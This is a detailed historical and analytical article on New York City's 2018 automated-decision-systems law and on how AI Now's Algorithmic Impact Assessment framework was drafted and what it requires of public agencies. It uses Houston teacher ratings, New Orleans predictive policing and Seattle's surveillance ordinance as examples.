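# How Dillon Reisman and AI Now drafted the 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment framework

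## What did New York City's 2017 law on automated decisions require?

In January 2018, New York City enacted Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee the automated systems its agencies use. The next month, the AI Now Institute at New York University released for comment a first version of its proposal for algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), in which a public agency discloses an automated decision system, examines it and opens it to public challenge. AI Now released the final report, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, that April.

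An automated decision system is software, a statistical model or an algorithm that makes decisions or helps people make them. The term also covers the system's data and the people who use it. The best-known example is the risk score used in criminal courts. As City & State explained in *Secret Formulas* (2017), the score weighs factors such as previous arrests to estimate whether a defendant will come back for court dates, and a judge may consult it when setting bail. Predictive policing uses statistics to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it, and school systems use algorithms to rate teachers.

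All three had drawn complaints by 2017. Dwyer (2017), in *The New York Times*, reported that the news organization ProPublica had checked the risk scores of 7,000 people and found that the predictions of reoffending were wrong about 40 percent of the time. The software also falsely marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Dwyer also mentioned a New York City teacher who scored 97 for teaching sixth-grade math and 6 for teaching seventh. On predictive policing, Levinson-Waldman (2017), in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, reported critics' concern that software using biased police records sends officers back to neighborhoods they already overpolice.

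Impact assessments are much older than this software. Before building a highway, for example, officials write down the expected effects on a river or nearby residents, compare alternatives, and usually take public comments. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to conduct such studies. New York's bill started instead from the idea of publishing computer code.

### The bill of August 2017

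James Vacca, a Democrat from the East Bronx, chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology and was in his last term. His interest in formulas went back decades. In the 1970s, the New York City-RAND Institute built a model that officials reportedly used to justify closing Bronx fire stations during a wave of arson. In the 1980s, when Vacca was a district manager, formulas hindered his requests for more police officers. He told City & State in 2017 that he still did not know how the police department set the number of officers at each station house. In *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, he told ProPublica that its work on risk scores had inspired the bill.

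Vacca and two aides, Zachary Hecht and Malaika Jabali, started drafting a bill in May 2017, according to Powles (2017) in the *New Yorker* article *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable*. Vacca introduced it on 24 August as Int. 1696. It would have added 71 words to the city's open data law, by Kagan's count in *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*. The bill applied to any agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or police people. Such an agency would have had to publish the system's source code and let anyone submit data to the system and see the output. Agencies would have had four months to comply.

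Harihareswara (2017), in *Supporting Int 1696-2017 for Source Code Transparency in New York City*, noted that Vacca credited published work by three researchers, danah boyd, Cathy O'Neil and Kate Crawford, with shaping the bill. Crawford later co-wrote AI Now's April report, but nothing in Vacca's credit suggests that she helped to draft the bill.

### The hearing of 16 October 2017

So many people came to the committee's hearing that the staff moved it to a larger room. Vacca called it the best-attended meeting the committee had ever had. Most of the public witnesses supported the bill, some with amendments, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), AI Now's history of the episode. Rashida Richardson, who edited that history, had testified for the New York Civil Liberties Union. The supporters included the Brennan Center for Justice (a law and policy institute), public defenders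 from the Bronx and Brooklyn, the Legal Aid Society and the civic technology group BetaNYC. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that nobody in the room opposed transparency as a goal, but that people disagreed about how to achieve it.

The city administration sent Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the information technology department, and Craig Campbell of the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics. Sunderland objected mainly on security grounds, saying that published code would be "a roadmap for bad actors" who wanted to attack city systems. Education Week (2017) reported that he also said the city might have trouble even identifying the relevant code for some older software. Officials also feared that people who understood a system could game it to get services, and they thought the bill was far too broad. Campbell told Vacca, "I mean, if you use a computer program, you're using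 an algorithm."

The objection that the bill was too broad was fair, and it remained an issue after the bill. The security objection was harder to judge because the risk depended on the system. The police department had already made a similar argument in court, saying that criminals could use the code of its predictive policing program to learn where officers would patrol. Levinson-Waldman called that risk remote because such programs identify areas where officers should spend part of a shift and do not reveal each officer's position. The Brennan Center had requested records about the program in July 2016 under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The department refused in a one-page letter, rejected an appeal, and released documents, without the source code, only after the center sued in December. Supporters of the bill saw this as a reason not to rely on existing law.

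Witnesses disagreed more sharply about trade secrets. Taline Sanassarian of Tech:NYC, a trade group, warned that requiring companies to put proprietary code on public websites would have a "chilling effect" on their willingness to do business with the city. Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for the mayor's office, later told Julia Powles that publication would breach the city's contracts and drive other vendors away. Testifying for BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2017) argued in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)* that trade secrets should never stand in the way of accountable government. Powles, who testified with two Cornell Tech colleagues, Helen Nissenbaum and Thomas Ristenpart, predicted that companies would make "broad and baseless" secrecy claims. The three proposed a compromise that emphasized data and did not require full publication of code.

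Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who had studied such contracts, pointed out to Powles that New York would be the biggest customer many of these vendors ever had. A city with that much purchasing power can require openness in new contracts, even if it cannot easily renegotiate existing ones. Goodman also told Government Technology that the code would not need to be made public if someone independent audited the software for bias.

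Several people who wanted transparency doubted that source code would provide much of it. An attendee's rough notes, posted by abehmiel (2017) as *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17*, record testimony from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that the same algorithm can give different results when trained on different data, so the code alone explains little. Charlie Moffett, a graduate student at New York University, said most people would not understand the code anyway. The city's high-school assignment system, one of Vacca's favorite examples, supports their doubts. Neil Dorosin, who had helped set it up, told Education Week that its matching algorithm was already public and even had a Wikipedia page, but parents still found it baffling.

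Experts can make more use of source code than the public can. The Legal Aid Society's DNA specialists told the committee that they had no way to verify the software that the city's medical examiner had used on complex DNA samples. The same month, a federal judge granted ProPublica's request to lift the protective order on that program's code, and ProPublica published the code. Kagan thought the raw code was meaningless to the public, and noted that it took a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science to convey what was in it. The student could not have written that review without the code.

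Two other suggestions from the hearing were closer to what AI Now would propose a few months later. BetaNYC asked for a single public catalog of the city's algorithms, with an annual report on their use. According to the attendee's notes, the Bronx Defenders wanted the city to carry out "equity assessments" of court algorithms before using them, which would in effect have been impact assessments.

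### From disclosure to a task force

Vacca told Powles that many stakeholders wanted to move more slowly than his first draft did because "we are going into unknown terrain." The bill went through several versions over October and November. One of them, as Richardson described it, kept a good deal of disclosure and created a task force. The mayor would have had to publish a list of every automated decision system the agencies used, with each system's purpose and the decisions it made or assisted. The city would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of what prevented it. Powles wrote that the administration rejected an intermediate draft, possibly the same one, that would have compelled agencies to report to the task force.

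The final version, Int. 1696-A, dropped every disclosure requirement and kept only the task force. The committee approved it on 7 December 2017, and the full Council passed it 47–0 on 11 December.

Mayor Bill de Blasio never signed the law. A New York City bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days, and the city's lawyers certified that he had neither approved nor disapproved this one. The New York City Council's file on *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) lists 11 January 2018 as the enactment date and 17 January as the day the bill came back unsigned. Some accounts wrongly say he signed it, including Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018), a post on a law journal's website, which dates the signing to 11 January.

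### What Local Law 49 required

The official text, the New York City Council's *A Local Law In relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), defines an automated decision system as a computerized implementation of an algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". The system may use machine learning or other artificial intelligence techniques, but it doesn't have to. It qualifies even if a human makes the final decision, because the definition includes systems that only assist. The law applies only to systems that agencies use for decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public, and only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. It therefore covers the police department but not independently elected officials such as the comptroller. Even with these limits, it covers an enormous amount of ordinary software, as Campbell complained in October.

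The mayor, or someone the mayor designated, was to appoint the whole task force and its chair. Members had to include experts in the fairness, accountability and transparency of such systems, and people from charities that represent New Yorkers affected by them. The task force then had to make recommendations on at least six matters:

- (a) criteria for choosing which agency systems should fall under the procedures it recommended;
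- (b) a procedure for people affected by a decision to ask for an explanation of it, and get one;
- (c) a procedure the city could use to find out whether a system has a disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse effect on one group than on others whether or not anyone intended it, on grounds that include race, age, disability and citizenship;
- (d) a procedure for dealing with harm to a person from a system that turns out to have such an impact;
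- (e) a process for publishing enough about each system to let the public "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it, with technical information "where appropriate";
- (f) whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data, leaving aside systems it had already retired.

Item (a) left the task force to work out how broadly the rules should apply. Item (e) is what remained of Vacca's source code requirement. Item (d) covers people harmed by a system only if the system also treats a protected group worse. The New York Civil Liberties Union had told the committee about a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had coded more than 900 mistakes, causing the state to wrongly deny Medicaid to cancer patients and pregnant women. A person harmed by that kind of error in New York could not have used the procedure in (d) unless someone also showed a disparate impact.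 Item (c) called for a way to test systems for such an impact, but the list did not require the task force to recommend that agencies run the test before they bought or switched on a system.

The closing provisions limited the law further. Under clause 6, nobody had to comply with the task force's recommendations, and no information had to be disclosed if doing so would break the law, interfere with police investigations or operations, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. Another clause let the mayor or the chair restrict attendance at task force meetings on the same grounds. The statute thus incorporated the vendors' argument from October and included no test for whether a claim of secrecy was justified. Harihareswara (2017), in *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems*, called the amended bill a compromise and noted that it gave the Council no guaranteed say in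 who sat on the task force and did not mention public hearings. Powles thought the bigger weakness was that the task force had no power to make agencies hand anything over. It would have to rely on voluntary disclosure, when even the Council could not readily find out what agencies spent on algorithmic services.

The law took effect immediately, on 11 January 2018, and gave the mayor 120 days, until 11 May, to convene the task force. (Richardson's history dates the law to 17 January but also gives the 11 May deadline, which fits only the earlier date.) The task force had 18 months from its creation to report to the mayor and the speaker of the Council, so one set up on the last permitted day would have had until 11 November 2019. The mayor then had ten days to put the report online, and the task force would dissolve 60 days after submitting it.

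Until then the law required nothing of the agencies themselves, which could keep buying and using automated systems as before. What they should have to disclose or examine was still open to proposals. A coalition of advocates and researchers wrote to the mayor about the task force on 22 January, and AI Now published its framework in February, before the city had named any of the task force's members.

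## Who wrote the framework, and how did it go from draft to final report?

AI Now was about three months old when it released the February framework. New York University launched the institute on 15 November 2017, a month after the City Council's hearing on Vacca's bill, to study how artificial intelligence affects society. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it. The AI Now name had already been used for symposiums in July 2016 and July 2017.

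According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, both founders also worked for technology companies, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the founder and leader of Google's Open Research group. They had just joined the faculty of NYU's engineering school. Six NYU schools supported the institute, which also had a partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Whittaker said the partnership would help the institute understand the communities that AI affects most.

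AI Now had taken a position on government algorithms before the launch. On 18 October 2017, two days after the Council hearing, it published its second annual report, which Crawford and Whittaker wrote with Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo. The first of its ten recommendations was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In its press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) asked agencies to stop immediately and move to systems that they could justify through "validation, auditing, or public review", but it conceded that nobody had developed standard methods for testing such systems. An agency that accepted the recommendation would not have known what it had to do before bringing a system back into use, and the AIA was a procedure for that step.

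Andrew Selbst, one of the two editors of the 2017 report, had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in a law review article. In the April report, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) described their proposal as a complement to his.

### What Schultz and Reisman had worked on

Jason Schultz taught law at New York University and had already written with Crawford. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2013), they argued that privacy law is misdirected because it mostly protects people when a company collects their data, by requiring notice or consent. The retailer Target had predicted which of its customers were pregnant from their shopping. It never collected a record of a pregnancy, so there was no moment of collection to regulate. They saw a similar gap in housing law. Officials can act against a landlord whose advertisement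 says "female renters preferred" because they can read the words, but a landlord who uses a model to choose who sees the advertisement leaves no such evidence.

Crawford and Schultz proposed regulating decisions made with big data as well as the collection of data. Under American law, the government cannot take away someone's liberty or property without due process, which includes a chance to see the evidence, contest it and appeal. They wanted similar rights for people whom private companies judge with big data, and called this "procedural data due process". They built on law professor Danielle Citron's work on government computer systems and thanked her for feedback. The *Boston College Law Review* published the final version, Crawford and Schultz (2014).

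The AIA framework applied the idea to government again. It gives the public a period to challenge an agency, and the April report cites the 2014 article in its discussion of appeals. Citron was among those who commented on the framework.

Dillon Reisman had a background in computer science. According to Lawfare's contributor biography, Reisman was a software engineer on Google's privacy team, advising product teams and building infrastructure to protect user data. Reisman then worked as an independent research engineer with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. By April 2018, Reisman was a technology fellow at AI Now, according to the ACLU's contributor page.

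The Princeton work was about the hidden companies that track people across websites. *The Princeton Web Transparency and Accountability Project* (Narayanan and Reisman, 2017) described a monthly census of a million websites. The project's software controlled a full copy of the Firefox browser, so that it would behave like a real visitor, and logged the cookies, network requests and scripts it encountered. Researchers could also give the browser a history typical of, say, men or women. In one study, the team read code that an outside testing service had left on web pages and found that news sites were showing different headlines to different readers to see which got more clicks.

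The researchers could do all this without permission, because a website has to send its code to the visitor's browser. With a court's risk score, outsiders usually see only a number, and they need the agency or the vendor to let them look any further. To address this problem, the framework calls for meaningful access, which means continuing access that is sufficient for outside researchers and auditors to find problems. Narayanan and Reisman had already argued that web tracking needed external oversight. They also thought that even if companies and governments were open about their systems, understanding the effects on society would still take empirical research.

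The April report's argument about outside researchers could just as easily have come from Crawford as from Reisman, since that part of the report cites an article Crawford wrote with Mike Ananny on the limits of transparency.

### The January letter

All four authors signed a letter to Mayor de Blasio on 22 January 2018, eleven days after Local Law 49 took effect. The letter, Brennan Center for Justice's *NYC Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2018), has 16 signers. Several, including Rashida Richardson of the New York Civil Liberties Union, represented groups that had supported Vacca's bill in October. Arvind Narayanan, Reisman's co-author, signed for the Princeton center.

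The letter was about who should sit on the task force. Its list of outside candidates has 30 entries, including many of the signers or their organizations. The entry for AI Now names Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker but not Reisman, for reasons not stated in the letter.

The signers also suggested appointing city officials, including Don Sunderland and Craig Campbell, who had spoken for the administration against the original bill. They advised the mayor not to appoint the police department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice or the medical examiner's office, because those agencies' systems had drawn lawsuits or public criticism. They also wanted every member to disclose ties to vendors of systems the city used. That could have applied to Crawford and Whittaker, depending on what the city bought from Microsoft and Google.

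Data & Society (2018), a research institute whose founder danah boyd was another signer, asked readers to tweet at the mayor. It also pointed out that anyone could call the city's 311 line and have a letter to him transcribed and sent for free.

The signers' recommendations did not cover what the task force should conclude or what agencies should have to do. AI Now made its proposal on those questions the following month.

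### The February framework and the comments

AI Now released the framework in February, between 21 and 48 days into the 120 that the law gave the mayor to convene the task force. There is little independent evidence about the release, and none confirms its exact date or stated purpose. Reisman and colleagues did not mention an earlier version in the April report, and journalists who covered that report treated the proposal as new. The two versions could not be compared line by line. The best evidence of the revision is in the April report's acknowledgements and notes.

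The April report thanks 26 people by name, along with the attendees of a conference at Princeton, "for their helpful comments on the AIA framework." So a version of the framework circulated before April. The acknowledgements do not show how many of the 26 responded to a public call for comments and how many the authors approached privately.

Many of the 26 commenters were already part of the same discussion. By a count of the notes, at least eight had written something the report cites, including Citron, Selbst and Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* is the source for its discussion of "black boxes". Julia Powles, who had testified on Vacca's bill, also commented, as did Kade Crockford and Nicole Ozer, whose cited articles appeared on the websites of ACLU affiliates in Massachusetts and Northern California. The list gives no affiliations, so it is hard to tell whether any vendors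 took part.

Craig Campbell is on the list too. He may be the Campbell from the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics who had complained that Vacca's bill would cover any computer program. If so, he also commented on AI Now's alternative. The April report makes much the same point when it warns agencies against a definition so broad that they would have to assess a spell-checker. Campbell may have prompted that warning, or it may already have been in the February framework.

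The conference took place on Saturday 10 March, according to Princeton CITP's *AI and Ethics* (2018). Ed Felten, another of the named commenters, helped open it. Speakers and participants could talk directly in small groups, which would have been a good place to discuss a draft, although the event's page does not mention AIAs. If the attendees gave their comments that day, the authors were still collecting feedback in the second week of March.

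The notes confirm that the authors were still revising the text about three weeks before publication. They cite an article by Crockford from 8 March and a news story from 14 March about New Orleans ending its relationship with the data analysis company Palantir. They also describe the progress of Seattle's disclosures about surveillance technology as of 15 March and record visits to several web pages on 16 March. None of this could have been in a February text. One note dates an *Education Week* article to 18 March 2018, but the web address shows that it is from December 2013, so someone may have entered the day they looked it up.

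Newer examples do not prove that the proposal itself changed. The April report has passages labeled "Challenge" on issues such as trade secrets and who would pay outside auditors. They read like replies to commenters, but the authors could have thought of the same objections in February.

Dave Gershgorn's Quartz article about the report, reprinted by Route Fifty as *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018), contains further evidence of editing. Gershgorn quoted a warning that governments without a framework for accountability would be "unable to know or respond to bias, errors, or other problems." The report on AI Now's website has a milder version of the sentence, in which it would be "difficult for them to identify or respond to" those problems. Gershgorn also wrote that, according to the authors, vendors who claim trade secrecy shouldn't bid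 for government work. The report on the website recommends only that agencies make vendors waive secrecy over information related to accountability.

The simplest explanation is that Gershgorn quoted an advance copy or the first version AI Now put online, and that someone later softened the wording. The quotation might also come from the February framework, though Gershgorn attributed it to a "new report".

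### Publication in April

AI Now's page for the report, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (2018), gives the publication date as 9 April, day 88 of the 120. Murtha (2018), in *Holding Public Algorithms Accountable*, an article for a healthcare business site, dates the report to 10 April. AI Now's date is probably right, because StatsChat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, recommended the report on 10 April, and that day in New Zealand was over by 8 a.m. on 10 April in New York.

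Both releases therefore came while the mayor was still supposed to be choosing the task force. The timing suggests they were attempts to influence it, though the April report does not state that aim. The report addresses public agencies in general and never mentions Local Law 49 or the task force by name. The closest it comes is a note explaining that New York's purchasing process makes a useful model because the city was "in the process of evaluating algorithmic accountability". A journalist for Apolitical, a website for public servants, wrote that the proposal built on AI Now's lobbying of the city for stronger rules.

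On 10 April the ACLU published an article by every author except Schultz, *Algorithms Are Making Government Decisions. The Public Needs to Have a Say.* Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford wrote partly for legislators, and listed problems that a law on AIAs would need to solve, such as how to fund outside researchers and what to do about vendors who resist disclosure. They insisted that the law should require vendors to waive trade secrecy for any information that oversight depends on.

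The article also argued for involving researchers from many fields, using an example that is not in the report. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a tool that helps staff judge the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. Some researchers had studied how the tool makes its predictions, while others had studied how county employees use it or how it affects the people it scores. An audit of the software alone would have missed much of this. The ACLU published the article in a series on AI and civil liberties and noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

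Early press coverage was favorable and mostly repeated the report. Murtha reproduced its five key elements word for word and applied them to health agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, while noting that the report did not deal specifically with healthcare. Route Fifty's *Assessing the impact of algorithms* (2018) summarized the process for state and local officials, and ran a correction on 18 April because it had got AI Now's name and affiliation wrong. Neither these two articles nor Gershgorn's quoted an agency official or a vendor, so they reveal little about whether the people who would have to carry out the assessments thought they could.

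### Reisman as spokesman

The interview with Apolitical is undated, but its references to other events place it in 2018. In it, Reisman explained the proposal mainly as a matter of fairness to the people affected. "You could call it fundamental justice," Reisman said. Reisman argued that people should have notice when these systems make major decisions about them, and a chance to respond and contest their use. This is close to the due process argument that Crawford and Schultz had made years earlier.

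Reisman also called public servants "in many ways the experts on their own processes" and said a big part of the proposal was making sure they stayed aware of what their systems were doing. This is a more sympathetic view of agencies than the 2017 report's demand that they stop using black boxes at once.

Reisman thought the proposal was one of the first to address algorithmic accountability "outside of the academic context", and said that governments in the United States had failed to deal with the issue. The first claim is plausible if Reisman meant that it was one of the first detailed procedures an agency could adopt, since Selbst's version had appeared in a law review. The second is a little harsh on New York, whose Council had at least tried to address the issue, and on Seattle, whose disclosure rules for surveillance technology the April report holds up as an example.

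Reisman's name comes first on both the report and the ACLU article. The order on the report is not alphabetical and puts the institute's two founders last, so the authors presumably chose it for a reason, and Reisman may well have done the largest share of the work. But being first author and giving interviews does not show who wrote which part, and no source divides the text among the four authors. In the acknowledgements, the authors also thank Amanda Levendowski and Rashida Richardson, separately from the commenters, for "help drafting and editing this report."

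## What does the April report ask an agency to do?

Under the April report's framework, an agency must publish four things, in a fixed order, before it makes a final decision to use an automated decision system: its definition of that term, a description of the system, a self-assessment, and a plan for letting outside researchers study the system. The public then comments and can challenge the agency if it does the work badly. The agency renews the assessment at regular intervals. Reisman and colleagues left most other details to each agency or to the lawmakers who might adopt the framework.

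Teacher evaluation is a good example to follow through these steps, because the authors drafted a definition for it and a federal court had already examined one district's system. Houston began rating teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), made by the software company SAS, in the 2011–12 school year. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, which measures how much the figure could vary by chance:

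Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

An index of 2 or more earned the highest of five ratings, and an index below −2 earned the lowest. Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.2 points. The index would be −2.5, and the teacher would receive a rating of "well below" average. Student performance initially made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

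### Defining the systems

The agency first publishes its own definition of "automated decision system". For an education agency, Reisman and colleagues suggested "systems, tools, or statistical models" that it uses to evaluate an individual teacher's performance in the classroom. This definition clearly covers EVAAS. Its literal wording also covers the paper form a principal fills in while watching a lesson, so a district would want to add that the tool must be automated.

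An agency can borrow its definition of an automated decision system from another government and reuse it in later assessments. It has to publish a definition even if it thinks it has no such systems, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable. Including a system's users in the definition would have mattered in Houston, where teachers alleged that the district had a policy of matching their classroom ratings to their EVAAS scores. If it did, the scores influenced a part of the appraisal that was supposed to be separate, and an assessment of the software alone would have missed this.

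The report uses the example of an official spell-checking notes from an important meeting to warn against defining systems too broadly. Predictive policing shows that a definition can also be too narrow. European data protection law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person, which would leave out software that predicts crime by location. Such software can still lead to more police being sent to some communities than others, so the report suggests separate wording for systems that predict crime trends and recommend where to use police resources.

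The April report also asks that every definition include systems that might have a disparate impact. This is sensible but hard to apply at this stage, because an agency may not know whether a system could have such an impact until it has done the assessment.

### Disclosure and self-assessment

Next, the agency discloses its existing and proposed systems, including each system's purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable. Houston would have had to announce its plan to rate teachers with EVAAS and explain how much the scores would count. A public list would also help people who request government records. Reisman and colleagues described a University of Maryland project in which students asked agencies in all fifty states about criminal risk scores, and sometimes had to explain to officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

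The self-assessment covers possible inaccuracy, bias and harm, and what the agency will do about them. It should be detailed enough for experts to examine and include a plain summary for everyone else. The agency should talk to affected communities before the formal comment period and explain why the system will do them more good than harm.

Houston's school district would have had much to assess in its teachers' scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that a score could be wrong for reasons ranging from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code. The district did not check the scores it received from SAS, and it would not promptly correct a score even after someone found a mistake. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the teachers also claimed the method put those who taught English-language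 learners or high-achieving students at risk of lower scores.

### Access for outside researchers

The fourth publication is a plan for meaningful access. Researchers would normally get access after the agency starts using the system, within a reasonable limit such as six months. A teacher could therefore receive a bad rating before any outsider had checked how the ratings worked. During the comment period, researchers could ask for an earlier review if the self-assessment was inadequate or left a risk unaddressed.

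Reisman and colleagues thought many studies would need only a system's inputs and outputs and some simple information about the algorithm, without the source code. They expected agencies to hand over training data or records of past decisions in many cases. For Houston, that could mean students' test results matched to named teachers. They did not explain how to protect the people in such records, beyond suggesting that community review boards could help steer and review research proposals.

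For accountability, the April report says agencies should keep a public log of who gets access and why, and let affected communities suggest researchers and help choose the research questions. It also says researchers should publish their findings openly, after a delay if necessary.

### Comments, challenges and renewal

Agencies can take comments on each publication separately or on all of them together. If an agency refuses to fix a problem after the comment period, the public should be able to go to an oversight body or directly to court. Possible grounds for a challenge include leaving a system off the list, doing a poor self-assessment, and letting a vendor block access with excessive claims of secrecy.

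Houston's teachers had no such process. They sued in 2014, more than two years after the ratings began. In May 2017 the court let their due process claim go ahead because they had no way to verify their scores. Loewus reported that the district settled that October, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. Under the framework, the union could have raised the same objection before the district bought the system. The district might still have gone ahead, but it would have had to respond to the objection publicly.

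The agency then renews the assessment, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comments and challenges. If nothing significant has changed, a brief update is enough. The report does not require an agency to renew early when it puts a system to a new use. For example, if Houston had started a two-year cycle in 2011, it would not have had to assess its 2012 decision to use low scores against teachers until 2013.

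### Why the assessment comes before the contract

An agency has the most freedom before it signs a contract, when it can still negotiate over problems, choose another vendor or drop the idea. Selbst (2018) explained in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* that once officials have committed money, they stop asking whether to go ahead and ask only how. Someone helping to write the assessment may also be the person who would have to admit that the purchase was a mistake.

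A rule that applied only to purchases would miss systems that agencies get for free. In February 2018, Type Investigations (2018) and The Verge revealed that New Orleans police had used donated software from Palantir for six years. Mayor Mitch Landrieu had signed the agreement in February 2012. Analysts used it to find connections between people, and listed about 3,900 they considered at highest risk of involvement in gun violence because of a link to an earlier shooter or victim. The gift never went through public procurement, and City Council President Jason Williams had not heard of it.

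City officials disputed parts of this account. According to Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*, Landrieu's office said the agreement had not needed the council's approval because no money changed hands. Police said they mainly used the software to search records across different databases, and rejected the label "predictive policing". They acknowledged that two analysts had used it to assess people's risk of gun violence, though one of the analysts said little came of them.

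Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to carry out an AIA before deploying any system, "no matter how it was acquired". That would include gifts, systems bought with federal grants (such as a surveillance drone in Seattle), and technology that private foundations pay for. They argued that an AIA in New Orleans would have led to closer review of the system there and possibly its rejection.

Residents would probably have learned about the software much sooner. But the police would have written the definition, and officials who regarded the software as a search tool might have left it out. Residents who had never heard of the software could not have challenged its omission. One analyst also used Excel, rather than Palantir's software, to build a "gang-member scorecard" that ranked people by the gun-related events linked to them. A definition that includes that spreadsheet but not a spell-checker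 has to depend on what the agency does with the software.

The April report also makes a small error about how the Palantir contract ended. It says the mayor's office let the contract expire after the investigation, but it had lapsed about a week before the story appeared. In March the office said it would not renew the contract, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). By October, the next mayor's administration was working on a new tool to identify high-risk residents, according to The Lens's *Months after end of predictive policing contract* (2018).

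### What the authors borrowed and changed

The AIA's main model was the environmental impact statement, the study required by the National Environmental Policy Act. The AIA keeps the early study and the public comments but leaves out the comparison of alternatives, which Selbst considered essential. Federal rules required an agency to examine all reasonable options, including doing nothing. Under the AIA, Houston would have had to explain why EVAAS would benefit the affected communities, but would not have had to compare EVAAS with another rating method or with its old appraisals.

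The AIA improves on the environmental model, which traditionally did not require agencies to check later whether the predictions in an environmental statement were right. Regular renewal and continuing access for researchers would give people a chance to check an AIA's predictions.

The authors also drew on privacy reviews and on the data protection impact assessments required by European law. An organization that finds a high risk in one of these assessments has to consult its data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that the European assessments cover private companies as well as public bodies, but that organizations do not share them with the public and outside researchers have no built-in role. The AIA covers only public agencies and opens the process to the public and outside researchers.

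The AIA most closely resembles Selbst's algorithmic impact statements. Under that proposal, a police department would explain its design choices, measure how well each option worked and compare their disparate impacts. The public would comment twice, first on what the study should cover and then on a draft. Selbst limited the proposal to policing but thought that extending it to all public agencies was "not necessarily a large logical leap". The AIA covers all public agencies but gives fewer instructions about what each study must contain.

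Seattle had already put a stricter process into law for surveillance technology. Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) requires a department to hold a community meeting, write an impact report and get the council's approval before acquiring such technology. The law counts grants and donations as acquisitions, so it would have covered a gift like Palantir's if the software met its definition of surveillance. A department also needs the council's approval for any material change in how it uses the technology, which is the kind of change Houston made in 2012. The law has exemptions, including one for police body cameras.

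The April report misprints the number of this law as 123576; the correct number is 125376, according to the City of Seattle's *Master List Surveillance Technologies* (2017). Reisman and colleagues praised the city's public list of technologies but noted that, as of 15 March 2018, departments had not started the impact reports for technology they already used. Under the law, departments had until the end of that month to start submitting requests. The council has since approved several groups of reports, according to the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*.

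The AIA also covers existing systems but sets no deadline for assessing them, and it does not require a vote by elected officials.

### How well the safeguards would work

Reisman and colleagues worried that agencies would treat the assessment as a box to tick. To prevent this, they wanted a right to challenge strong enough to stop an agency from using a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". This goes beyond federal environmental law, which lets an agency proceed even after it identifies a harm. But a court would need a standard for deciding whether a community benefits, and Reisman and colleagues did not offer one. Selbst also wanted courts to review the substance of an agency's choice, but warned that there is no agreed standard of fairness to judge it by.

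At a minimum, vendors' contracts had to waive trade secrecy for material such as tests of performance and disparate impact. The authors hoped vendors would then compete to be open. The waiver would have helped Houston, because SAS refused to reveal its algorithms even to the district. It might not have been enough for an individual teacher, since the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than a teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. Test results could show that EVAAS was unreliable in general without showing whether one teacher's score was wrong.

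The report's plan for funding outside audits was much weaker. It recognized that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, while in-house auditors might have conflicts of interest. It suggested that a government could fund an independent oversight body, similar to an inspector general's office, or set aside money to pay auditors. Because these are only suggestions, an agency could meet the requirement to plan for access even if no researcher could afford to use it.

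Selbst gave more thought to the agency's own costs. He argued that some expense usefully discourages police from adopting technology just because it is cheap. He also proposed a shorter process for systems that could pass a standard test for disparate impact. The AIA allows a brief update at renewal but no short version of the first assessment.

Finally, some harms are hard to measure. Harms of allocation deny people something, for example when they can't get a mortgage because of their zip code. Harms of representation reinforce a group's lower status, as when Google's photo software labeled images of black people as "gorillas". Reisman and his colleagues wanted agencies to consider both, but they gave no method for assessing harms of representation and relied mainly on public comments to reveal them.

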